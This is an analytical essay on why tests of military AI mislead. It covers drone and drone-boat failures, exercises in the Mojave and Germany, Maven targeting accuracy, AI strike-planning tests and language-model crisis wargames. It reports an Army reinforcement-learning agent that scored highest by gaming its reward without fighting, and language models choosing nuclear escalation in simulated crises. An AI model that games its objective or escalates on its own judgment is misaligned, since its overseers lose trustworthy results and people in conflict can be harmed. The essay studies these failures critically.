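Altius looked much better on a test range in Utah, where Anduril filmed one model flying into its target and setting it on fire. Spoils of War's *Drone Test*, a sceptical newsletter article, compares the video to an old Army trick of filling a test vehicle's ammunition compartments with water so that it wouldn't explode when hit. There is no evidence that Anduril rigged the test, but the video of one hit doesn't show how many attempts it took.

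### Crashes in Florida and idle boats off California

In November 2025, a military aircraft released an Anduril Altius drone over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, and it nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiralled to earth in a separate test. Anduril called such incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours. Reuters couldn't determine how many test flights had failed. The failure rate for air launches depends on how many there were, and two crashes in ten launches would be a terrible record even if two in 2,000 flight hours might be respectable for a cheap drone.

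In May 2025, the Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice during an exercise off California. According to the Wall Street Journal's account, reprinted in part in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, and crews spent the night towing them to shore, finishing at nine the next morning. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the problem was corrected immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril blamed a software fault, which it fixed before testing resumed.

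Stopping is a sensible precaution for a single boat that receives an order it can't use, and a simulator that scored each boat separately might well have counted it as safe. But a dozen boats drifting near other ships are a hazard.

The boats also failed together, which a simulation will not reproduce if it treats each boat's chance of breaking down as independent. If 30 boats each had an independent 5% chance of stopping, the probability of more than a dozen stopping at once would be less than one in a billion. A shared software fault makes this quite likely, and buying more boats does not protect a navy against such a fault as it does against random breakdowns.

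### Failing often as a way to develop weapons

Anduril answered the press in an essay titled "How Defense Technology Actually Gets Built" (title from Defense Tech Signals' *The Arsenal Isn’t Ready Yet*). The company wrote that "we do fail … a lot" and that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year at six sites. In *Yes, Blowing Shit Up Is How We Build*, Hart defends the practice by arguing that an explosion on a test range is better than one on the battlefield. (Hart is writing a book with the chief technology officer of Palantir, another defence software company.) Anduril also said that competitors were behind the stories, and its chief executive blames established contractors in Semafor's *Anduril CEO*. Even if that is true, the account of the Eglin crashes comes from an Air Force test summary.

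The argument for frequent testing is sound as far as it goes. If a fault shows up in a share $p$ of flights, the chance that $n$ independent test flights reveal it at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

A fault that appears in 5% of flights has a 95% chance of showing up within 60 flights. In an example from Anduril, engineers stopped an Altius demonstration after noticing a launch tube recoiling dangerously, corrected the software and flew two days later. Testing exposed the problem, which caused only a short delay.

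But $p$ depends on the conditions of the test. If a fault appears only under Russian jamming, $p$ is zero on a range without jamming, so thousands of flights there will not reveal it. Ukrainian soldiers found the Ghost's weakness in combat, so the early Ghost does not support the company's defence. Anduril then redesigned the drone with the soldiers' advice and says that the new version, Ghost X, later met the company's standards in Ukraine and in American electronic warfare tests.

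The Eglin crashes fall somewhere in between. They happened in a test and caused no known injuries, but Anduril was already describing Altius as battle-ready and able to launch from the air. A crash is normal for a prototype but more worrying for a product that a customer may already be relying on, and Taiwan's army had received 131 Anduril drones that year.

Anduril calls the reported incidents a "tiny fraction" of its tests. That fraction counts only the failures journalists heard about, so it isn't a failure rate. A failure rate that fell from one version to the next under equally hard conditions would be better evidence, but Anduril hasn't published one.

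Anduril has published some favourable figures for its Ghost X drone. One Army brigade flew it for more than 200 hours in nearly 400 flights and "performed 300 percent more effectively" against a mock enemy than units without it, though Anduril doesn't define effectiveness. During an exercise in Germany in January 2025, one Ghost spun out of control and crashed because of a rotor problem, which the company says it fixed. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance but said it needed better power management in extreme cold.

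### Project Convergence in the Mojave

Extreme heat was the problem at the Army's Project Convergence exercise at Fort Irwin, California. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026) gives the dates as 20 to 29 July 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allied countries tried out more than 90 technologies. The main one was Next Generation Command and Control, a network and set of programs for sharing data and planning with the help of AI. The opponent was Blackhorse, a regiment based at Fort Irwin that plays the enemy in exercises.

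The Wall Street Journal described the results in October, and *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), recounts its report in detail. In temperatures near 43°C, servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and wouldn't recharge. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in ice water over failing antennas. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett's Anduril Bolt-M drone was supposed to stay in the air but had to land because of the heat. He said that a gust could push it into a hillside and that it lost its signal behind the peaks.

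The desert heat was foreseeable. C4ISRNet's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) describes temperatures of up to 120°F (49°C) at the first of these exercises, where the heat burst aircraft tyres on the runway. Anduril had also tested the Bolt-M in hot and cold conditions, but those tests may not have covered how the soldiers used it. In DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), Bennett says the drone got hotter the longer it hovered in search of a target. A test at the right air temperature can still be too easy if the flight is short or the drone hasn't been lying in the sun.

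According to the Journal, the soldiers flew the drones for only half their maximum endurance, to save power and avoid losing them. This can reduce a drone's usefulness by much more than half. Suppose a drone can fly for 40 minutes and needs 10 minutes to travel each way, which leaves 20 minutes to search the target area. If the crew limits the flight to 20 minutes, the drone has no time to search.

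DefenseScoop's reporter found that the scouts also kept flights short because they shared the sky with the rest of the division. They had only brief windows for flying, so they chose to make more flights at shorter distances. Once, a swarm of five small drones had to turn back because three helicopters carrying senior Army officials had entered its airspace. Bennett had flown the Bolt-M less than half its advertised range of more than 12 miles, but this doesn't prove that it couldn't go further.

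Many of the problems involved people carrying and operating the equipment. On the first day, scouts tried to carry one drone's case and 11 batteries up a mountain to an observation post. They arrived exhausted and decided that two batteries would be enough. Simulations usually start a drone with a full battery and leave out the work of carrying spares.

Manufacturers disputed some of the complaints. A drone from Theiss took 10 minutes to get airborne, but Ukrainian crews can launch one of similar size in under a minute. The company's founder said three minutes was normal, the drones were more than three years old, and untrained operators or another company's radio parts could cause delays. Teledyne, another manufacturer, questioned a soldier's account of slow assembly and a 30-second lag.

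The Army had kept manufacturers' staff out of the training area, which made the results more relevant to war but also made it harder to separate operator error from broken equipment. When the HX-2 did well in Lithuania, its manufacturer's engineers were there to help.

Several things worked. Lieutenant Nicholas LeClair lost two of his armoured vehicles on the first day, but his team later used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without revealing itself. Enemy jammers disrupted the video from some drones, but pilots recovered it by flying higher. A water-cooled drone operated day and night. The new data-sharing software let Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott plan a mission and issue orders in a third of the usual time.

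The exercise produced very little evidence about how well AI can fight. The Journal reported that the drones flew without full autonomy or any AI assistance. DefenseScoop mentioned automatic target tracking on some, but the soldiers still identified targets by looking at the video. Anduril said that the Bolt-M was connected to the new command network, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said their drones were.

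The Army called the exercise a success. A spokesperson said it was meant to let selected units try drones in local fights, not to fill the sky with autonomous weapons. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said it also tested suppliers' claims. By that standard, the overheated equipment was a useful result. When DefenseScoop asked, the Army's test command was still analysing how the network had performed. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the Army then awarded contracts worth $93.6 million in October for applications to run on the network.

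*Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a team of more than 100 people simulated neighbouring divisions and extra enemy forces during the exercise. The team mainly generated messages, and could send more of them to test how much traffic the network could carry. The Army is still developing its ability to simulate weak, intermittent or severed links, and the team hopes to have a better model of jamming and similar effects for the next exercise. The simulation could therefore test the network's capacity, but the Army needed real equipment in the desert to find out how a ridge or an overheated server affects it.

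### Onboard and remote computing

Losing signal is especially serious for a drone whose AI runs elsewhere. The most capable AI models need far more memory and electricity than a small drone can provide. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) takes up 500 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. A less capable model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes at the same precision and can run on a small computer.

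A developer can run a large model on a remote server and send it the drone's video by radio, or put a small model on the drone. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that an enemy can jam the link to a server, while a small model on board keeps working but handles a narrower range of tasks. The larger models are also too slow for many of a drone's jobs.

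Onboard computing uses battery power and produces heat, both of which were already problems in the Mojave. If a drone needs 300 watts to fly and its computer needs another 60, its flight time falls by a sixth.

The choice can make a remote system look good in tests and do badly in war. Suppose a remote model picks the right target 90% of the time when it is connected and never when it isn't, while an onboard model manages 60% regardless. If the link works a share $a$ of the time, the remote model is better only when

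$$0.9a > 0.6, \quad \text{or} \quad a > 67\%.$$

On a quiet range the link nearly always works, and the remote model's success rate is 30 percentage points higher than the other system's. If jamming reduces link availability $a$ to 40%, the remote model succeeds only 36% of the time, 24 points below the other system. A buyer who had seen only the quiet-range trial would choose the wrong system for use under jamming. The enemy also decides where to put the jammers, so the link is likely to be worst near the most valuable targets.

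A drone that uses the server when it can and its own model otherwise would succeed 72% of the time at the same level of jamming, though it has to carry both a radio and a computer. GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches. It estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones, if current trends continue. Once they fit, they would still have to be fast and reliable enough for combat.

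Another solution is to move the server closer. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a naval exercise in which a drone swarm sank the *Simpson*, a retired American frigate, while portable data centres on the ships processed images of more than twenty classes of vessel to train targeting models faster. The exercise succeeded with live hardware, but the target had no crew to defend it. A nearby server also needs its own power and cooling, as the troops at Fort Irwin learned.

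### Ukrainian drones against an American brigade

The Army faced a more experienced opponent in Combined Resolve, an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany in April and May 2026. About 3,500 American soldiers, mostly from an armoured brigade based in Texas, fought a mock enemy reinforced by Nemesis, a Ukrainian drone unit that had come from the war with Russia. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that the Ukrainians had easily defeated the Americans.

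Under the rules, a drone only had to approach or hover over a vehicle closely enough for an observer to record a hit, as Korabelov.info's *Exercises* explains. The Ukrainians scored hits so fast that the organisers had to send "destroyed" vehicles back in as new units, according to Meduza's *WSJ* (2026). One participant said heavy vehicles raised dust clouds that gave them away.

Both rules make it hard to estimate real losses from the mock ones. A drone that reaches a tank may fail to explode, or hit a part that its warhead can't penetrate. UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drone Operators Crushed NATO Troops During Exercises* reports that about ten Ukrainian operators "destroyed" 17 armoured vehicles in half a day at an earlier exercise. If one in five such approaches would have disabled a vehicle in war, the operators would have disabled three or four.

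Returning vehicles to the fight inflates total losses because the drones never run short of targets. Suppose an armoured force starts with 100 vehicles and drones hit 30% of those available each day. If the organisers replace the losses every night, the force will record 150 losses in five days. Without replacements, it would lose 83 at the same daily rate. The first day's loss of 30 is the same either way, so the earliest losses are the best evidence about the unit as it arrived.

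The Americans may also have had less protection than they would in war. Meduza reports that they had standard electronic warfare and counter-drone equipment, but the U.S. Army's *Eyes on the Horizon* notes that peacetime law limits jamming at many training areas in Western Europe. Captain Allan Watson, who commanded one of the American companies, writes in Task & Purpose's *My unit took on Ukraine’s ‘Nemesis’ drone hunters. Here’s what really happened* that his company lacked the counter-drone equipment it would have wanted. It also had to enter the 14-by-27-km training area through a single gate, with Ukrainian drones already overhead.

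Real combat could be worse in other ways. The drones carried no live munitions, so crews didn't have to rescue burned comrades or keep attacking after seeing friends die. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team* points out that such exercises are designed to defeat the visiting unit so that it learns.

The Americans improved over the two weeks they repeated the scenario. They spread out, hid their vehicles better and used more electronic warfare. Watson's company left the roads, where it expected to meet the drones, and drove through wooded gullies with slopes of up to 40 degrees. Old wargames that averaged the terrain within each hexagon might have ruled out those routes. His soldiers also hunted the drone operators, and the drones disappeared from the sky when they did.

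The early losses therefore partly reflected inexperience. They are good evidence that an armoured brigade with ordinary equipment and little practice against drones would be in serious trouble at first, but weak evidence of how many vehicles it would lose. They also aren't evidence of how well autonomous weapons work, because skilled people operated the drones. According to Kurs' *Ukrainian drones conditionally "destroyed" a US brigade during exercises in Germany*, the Ukrainians changed sides halfway through the exercise and helped the Americans attack, after which the Americans used their own drones more effectively.

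### The war with Iran

American forces used some of the newer systems in combat against Iran in 2026, though they still relied mainly on older, more expensive weapons. The Journal's report, as 凤凰网 relays it, describes successes, including the rescue of a helicopter's stranded crew with help from an uncrewed boat made by the American company Saronic. The rescue came a year after the Navy's boats had stopped dead off California, and it was evidence that an uncrewed boat could be useful in a real emergency. But it was a single mission, and the report doesn't say how much of it the boat carried out without human control.

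LUCAS, an attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, became one of the American forces' most successful cheap offensive weapons. It costs $10,000 to $55,000. The Pentagon keeps the price down by owning the design and having several companies build it.

A weapon as cheap as LUCAS can succeed with a hit rate that would look terrible in a demonstration. Suppose a $2 million cruise missile hits 90% of the time, so each hit costs about $2.2 million. At $55,000 each, LUCAS drones would match that cost per hit if only 2.5% of them struck their targets. This comparison ignores the cruise missile's larger warhead and the harm done by drones that miss. The report gives no hit rate for LUCAS, so the drones' success in Iran could reflect their accuracy, their low price or weak defences.

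## Software that identifies targets and drafts battle plans

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war with the help of the Maven Smart System. Maven, built by Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one screen, picks out possible targets and recommends weapons. If it picks the wrong building, even a drone or missile that works perfectly will hit the wrong place.

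### How image tests work

To test target-recognition software, developers usually start with a large set of images in which people have marked and labelled every object. They train the program on most of the images, then run it on the rest and compare its answers with the labels.

Describing how well a program identifies targets takes at least two numbers. The detection rate is the share of real targets that the program finds, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. The program gives each possible target a confidence score and raises an alert if the score passes a threshold. Developers can improve the detection rate by lowering the threshold, but this also produces more false alarms. An unexplained claim of "90% accuracy" could refer to either number, or to the share of all objects that the program labels correctly.

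Testing on stored images avoids errors in simulated physics because the images are real photographs. However, the images held back for testing often come from the same cameras, flights and places as the training images. When they do, a high score shows only that the program works on images similar to those it was trained on.

Training favours any pattern that predicts the label, even one that has little to do with the target. If nearly every tank in the training set stands on sand, the software may learn to look for a dark shape on pale ground, which won't work in a forest. A change of camera angle can be just as damaging. A missile launcher has wheels and a cab from the side, but from directly above it may be a plain rectangle, much like a lorry. Snow hides edges and tracks. Camouflage is worse than any of these because the enemy can keep changing it until the software fails.

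### A program that was "confidently wrong"

The best-known example is a test of an experimental targeting program, which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described in 2021. Defense One reported his account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first searched for one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. On the new data, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

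The 90% figure was the program's confidence in its own answers, not its earlier accuracy. Simpson said it had performed well under the original conditions but gave no figure, so the size of the fall to 25% accuracy is unknown. The result came from a test rather than combat, and the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so it is unclear which caused the fall.

The gap between the program's confidence and its accuracy is still alarming. A well-calibrated program is right about nine times in ten when it reports 90% confidence. An operator who trusted this program at 90% confidence would have accepted about three wrong answers for every right one. If the program had reported low confidence, the operator would at least have had a warning that something had changed.

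Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces have plenty of images from some angles and very few from others, and they can't photograph Chinese or Russian missiles at will. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images. This helps if the images are realistic, but it also reintroduces the sim-to-real gap into a test that had been free of it.

### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, which it was collecting faster than people could watch. Most of what the public knows about Maven's performance comes from the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson, who published a book on the project in 2026.

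The first algorithms went to Somalia at the end of 2017. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that special forces there found the software useless at first and disconnected it. It later became more helpful, and during one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed. Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. According to The Economist's review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses.

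In an example from the same review, models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan had only a 30% success rate in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The people themselves were no harder to recognise, so the models had presumably learned something about the background too.

In 2024, Bloomberg published the most widely quoted comparison of Maven with human analysts. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) relays the Pentagon's data, in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and the analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Livingstone gives no human score for those conditions, in which people also see less well, so Maven's disadvantage there could be larger or smaller than the overall gap of 24 points.

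Snow had been a known problem since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says the AI was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The American team gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian vehicles outside Kyiv, and had companies retrain the algorithms overnight. Tanks that had lost their turrets also caused trouble. The team kept about two dozen of more than 1,500 algorithms for Ukraine.

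Exercises had exposed some of these weaknesses without a war. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the series as moving from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. The cycle of development and testing took 90 days, so a fault found in one exercise could be fixed by the next.

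Live tests against practice targets are still easier than combat. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a live test in 2020 in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice before the system alerted a rocket launcher. The test showed that the whole chain could work, from image to launcher, but it was much weaker evidence that the software could find a tank whose crew was hiding it.

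Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system in Scarlet Dragon matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. The Army hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, each of the 20 people would have 72 seconds per decision, if they shared the decisions equally and each decision needed only one person.

### Evidence since 2024

The 60% and 84% figures are out of date because developers have kept retraining the software, and newer figures are scarce. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it arrived in Ukraine, but does not give the number of correct detections. Manson told Bateman that attempts to put target recognition on the drones had not succeeded, though the algorithms could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers.

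Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. He expected it to work better in large offensives against targets in the open. Many of Iran's fixed bases would be in the open, so even a good result there would be weak evidence of how it would perform in a war against well-hidden troops.

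No accuracy rate for Maven in the Iran war seems to be public. The official claims are about speed and volume. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, processes cut from hours or days to seconds, and threat warnings that reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 people use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Wide use suggests that people find the software helpful, but doesn't show how often its output is correct. If 1% of 13,000 targets were mistakes, 130 strikes would have hit the wrong place.

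One such mistake happened on the first day. A Tomahawk missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited by Livingstone (O'Connor gives 156). Sources briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence, and former officials blamed people rather than AI. O'Connor cites reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so the software's role in the strike remains unclear.

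If the outdated intelligence caused the error, a test on stored images would not have caught it. A program can correctly recognise a building and locate it exactly even when the database wrongly lists the building as part of a naval base.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the 2019 raid in Syria on the leader of Islamic State. American helicopters attacked the vehicle, killing two men and maiming a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Even if he was telling the truth, an image test would have scored the detection as a success, because there was a vehicle.

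Shabibi found no evidence that introducing Maven in Somalia reduced civilian harm, which instead rose. The military keeps secret how many strikes the software assisted, so outsiders can't tell whether it contributed to the rise. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Without those checks, the armed forces have no accuracy rate to publish.

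### Ten launchers among 10,000 objects

Even a reliable detection rate can mislead, because real targets are rare. Suppose an area contains 10,000 objects and ten of them are missile launchers. The software detects 90% of launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else:

$$0.90 \times 10 = 9 \text{ true alerts}, \qquad 0.05 \times 9{,}990 \approx 500 \text{ false alerts}.$$

Fewer than 2% of the alerts are correct, even though the software labels about 95% of all the objects correctly. The 95% figure is misleading because a program that never raised an alert would label 99.9% of the objects correctly and find no launchers.

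Test sets often hide this problem because developers need plenty of examples of each kind of object. If half of 1,000 test images show launchers, the same software produces 450 true alerts and 25 false ones. Its precision is then 95%, but only because launchers are so common in the test set.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the alerts in the large area to be right. Adding a second check is usually easier. If another sensor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to agree would leave about eight true alerts and 25 false ones. But if both sensors mistake the same decoys or shapes of lorry for targets, requiring agreement will remove far fewer false alerts.

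People can do the second look, and the American military says it uses Maven this way. At 30 seconds per alert, one analyst would need over four hours to check all 509, and would have to stay attentive through about 56 false alarms for every real launcher. One officer quoted by Kraus described approving the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That pace is reasonable when nearly every alert is right, but dangerous with this many false alarms.

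### Attack plans 400 times faster

The US Air Force has tested AI for planning attacks on targets in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The second experiment, DASH-2, took place in July 2025 at the Shadow Operations Center at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. The task was to work out detailed options for striking a given set of targets with specified aircraft and weapons.

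Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the AI produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but that not all of the plans would have worked. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, whose team led the test series, said a person would have to stay involved for the foreseeable future "to make sure they're all viable." TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that officials were enthusiastic and that Claude called the series "eye-opening", but that the algorithms could still propose bad or nonsensical options.

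The two reactions are compatible because speed and viability are different measurements. The speed figure is also a poor guide to how long it takes to get a plan that a commander can use. Suppose a human staff takes 40 minutes to draft a plan and 10 minutes to check it. AI that drafts 400 times faster needs 6 seconds, but the check still takes 10 minutes, so the whole job is only about five times faster. If half of the AI's plans fail the check, the staff will need to check two on average to find one that works, and the advantage falls to about two and a half times. If the staff feel obliged to check ten AI plans before choosing, they will take 100 minutes, twice as long as without AI.

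The method for judging whether a plan is viable matters even more. An experienced officer can spot an aircraft that lacks the fuel to return, or a bomb that doesn't fit the aircraft. But neither a quick review nor a checklist can establish that the plan would beat an enemy who reacts to it, so researchers often use a simulator to test this.

### Plans that win in their own simulator

*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Zhengzhou University in China that writes battle plans and tests them. Several AI agents divide the planning. One proposes routes, another estimates each route's chance of success and likely losses, and a third turns the results into timed orders for bombers and fighters. A rule-based checker sends back any plan that breaks the simulator's constraints. The finished plan then runs in ACTS, a two-dimensional simulator of aircraft attacking air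 defences.

Huang and colleagues noticed a weakness in older plan-testing systems, whose simulated enemies follow fixed scripts. They replaced the script with a language model trained to predict where the attacking aircraft will go, so that the defence can respond. Against this opponent, their planner succeeded in 61% of runs, compared with 49% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 3% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a Chinese model.

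This test fairly compares how well each planner writes plans for ACTS, but it doesn't estimate how the plans would do in war, because almost everything in it depends on that simulator. The checker enforces the simulator's rules, the opponent learned from records of simulated battles, and the simulator's formulas decide who wins. The opponent's predictions were far more accurate than those of general-purpose models, but the trajectories it predicted also came from ACTS.

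The simulator's formula for a weapon's chance of hitting shows what could go wrong. For a target at distance $d$ from a weapon with maximum range $R$, the chance is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = p_{\text{base}}\left(\alpha + \beta\left(1-\frac{d}{R}\right)\right), \qquad \alpha+\beta=1,$$

and it is zero beyond $R$. Take $p_{\text{base}}=0.8$ and $\alpha=0.5$ as an illustration. A missile has a 40% chance of hitting an aircraft at the very edge of its range and no chance at all a metre further out. A planner could therefore send bombers along a path just outside the circle and lose none of them. In war, the planner would have only an estimate of $R$, and if the true range were 5% longer, the whole route would be under fire. Testing the plan again in ACTS would never reveal this.

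The results also depend heavily on the simulated enemy. In the easier of two scenarios, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's plans succeeded 67% of the time when another language model, GLM-5, controlled the defence, but only 4% of the time against the specially trained opponent. Huang and colleagues treat the lower success rate as a sign of a better test, because a stricter opponent exposes more weaknesses. That helps find bad plans, but a stricter opponent isn't necessarily more realistic. Unlimited missiles would make an opponent stricter still, so the lower success rate doesn't establish which of the two defences is closer to a real one.

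### The squad that never fought

A US Army prototype has a similar problem. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a planning aid intended for the Army's new command network, the one troops tried out at Fort Irwin. The aid copies the positions of friendly and enemy units into a simulator, where a leader can rehearse a plan or a reinforcement learning agent can search for a better one. Corbett, who works at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, tested it with two squads of about ten soldiers each in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin.

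The friendly squad had to destroy the enemy squad. Corbett trained five versions of the agent, each in under four hours on an ordinary high-end computer, well within his limit of six. The version with the highest average score, 8.66 points, killed no enemies and lost no soldiers. The only version that killed anyone averaged 2.04 points. (It trained without the points for individual casualties, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.)

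Corbett thinks the agents probably settled too early on a mediocre solution. The scoring rule may have encouraged this. Destroying the enemy squad earned 5 points, plus 0.45 for each soldier killed, or 9.5 points for a squad of ten. Each decision that brought the friendly squad closer to the enemy earned 0.002. If all 5,000 steps in an episode counted as such decisions, an agent could earn 10 points by approaching the enemy throughout and never fighting. Victory also ended the episode, so an agent that won could earn no more points for approaching.

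Even a fully successful agent would have learned to fight in a simulator whose soldiers move in preset formations and can't take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead. A plan to rush across the village might work well in the simulator because nobody is firing from a window. Corbett acknowledges these gaps but says the simulator can still help a leader estimate movement times and the distances at which fighting might begin.

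For the next stage, he proposes methods that start from the leader's own plan and improve it, which should keep the agent from wandering around the village. He also suggests using the same simulator to estimate casualties and mission success before a larger study with people. That is a sensible way to find software faults, but it would be circular as evidence that the improved plans are better, since the agent would have improved them by the same simulator's standards. The study with people would be a more independent test, especially if some of them played the enemy and could use the buildings.

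### The same task with and without AI

Few published studies test AI on military work of this kind. In *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Washington think tank CSIS report that the number of studies benchmarking language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025. They found that only about 2% concerned defence, and that most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. Their own benchmark tests whether models escalate international crises, which is closer to the research on language models that play national leaders. The 2% comes from a simple search of a public repository of papers, so it leaves out classified work and may miss studies that use different terms. It is good evidence that there is little public research, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon has done none.

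Jensen and Atalan propose "uplift" studies, which compare how people perform the same task with and without AI. For Maven, this would answer a more useful question than the 2024 figures do. Those figures set analysts against software, although in practice analysts use the software. If analysts find 84% of objects, the software finds 60%, and they miss things independently, together they could find

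$$1 - (0.16 \times 0.40) \approx 94\%.$$

That assumes the analysts recognise every correct suggestion. If the software finds only objects they would have found anyway, the figure stays at 84%. If they stop searching for themselves and rely on the alerts, it could fall to 60%. Only a test of people and software together can show which figure is closest to the truth, and it would also have to count false alarms.

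In an uplift study of planning, the organisers could give many teams the same targets and aircraft, and randomly assign each team to work with or without AI. They would time each team until it had an approved plan, and officers who didn't know which teams had used AI would judge the plans. If 60% of plans made without AI were workable and AI raised that to 75%, the study would need about 150 independent plans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

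Jensen and Atalan also want these tests to include several opposing sides and degraded conditions, such as poor communications. They suggest running them in controlled wargames and simulated theatres of war. Those would be cheap enough to supply 300 plans, but the choice of simulator could determine the result. If the organisers score every plan in the simulator where the AI learned to plan, the teams with AI will have an advantage that may disappear against a real enemy. A simulator built by a different group, with people commanding the other side, would be a fairer test.

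## Language models in crisis wargames

Planners can check a battle plan for physical impossibilities, but researchers have no such check on a language model that plays a national leader in a nuclear crisis, because no model has ever handled a real one. Since 2024, researchers have put models through many simulated crises, often with alarming results. In the notation used earlier, these games give many values for $S$ but none for $L$ or $C$.

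The same wargame can be good evidence for one claim about a language model and almost worthless for another, because what counts as real-world performance depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model fires nuclear weapons in a certain game, other researchers can test it by playing the game again, without evidence from outside the game. Testing a claim about how the model would advise officials requires records of the advice officials received in real crises and what they did with it. Testing a claim about how human leaders would act requires human decisions to compare with the model's.

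### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) built a game in which copies of the same model controlled eight imaginary countries. On each of 14 simulated days, every country picked from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models, running each one ten times from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

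The average level of escalation was higher at the end than at the start in every condition, although most of the increases were not statistically significant. The countries kept arming themselves even when nobody had attacked. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. In the calm scenario, GPT-3.5 chose nuclear actions about 0.2% of the time, or 1.2 times per game, since each game contained several hundred actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm chose them about 7% of the time, or 20 times per game.

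Nobody played this game with people, so its results can't show whether human players would have been more careful. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts to play a different game. In 48 teams, the experts advised an American president in a crisis near Taiwan. The game had two moves and 21 possible actions, none of them nuclear. Three OpenAI models then simulated teams of experts in the same crisis.

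GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for ten actions and the newer GPT-4o for nine. These counts overstate how closely the models matched the experts, because "about as often" means only that the difference was not statistically significant. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated games, the two rates for an action that teams choose about half the time would have to differ by roughly 18 percentage points to be significant.

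Newer models have replaced all the models in both studies, so the rates are out of date. Later researchers kept the basic design, in which a model reads about a crisis and picks from a list of actions.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

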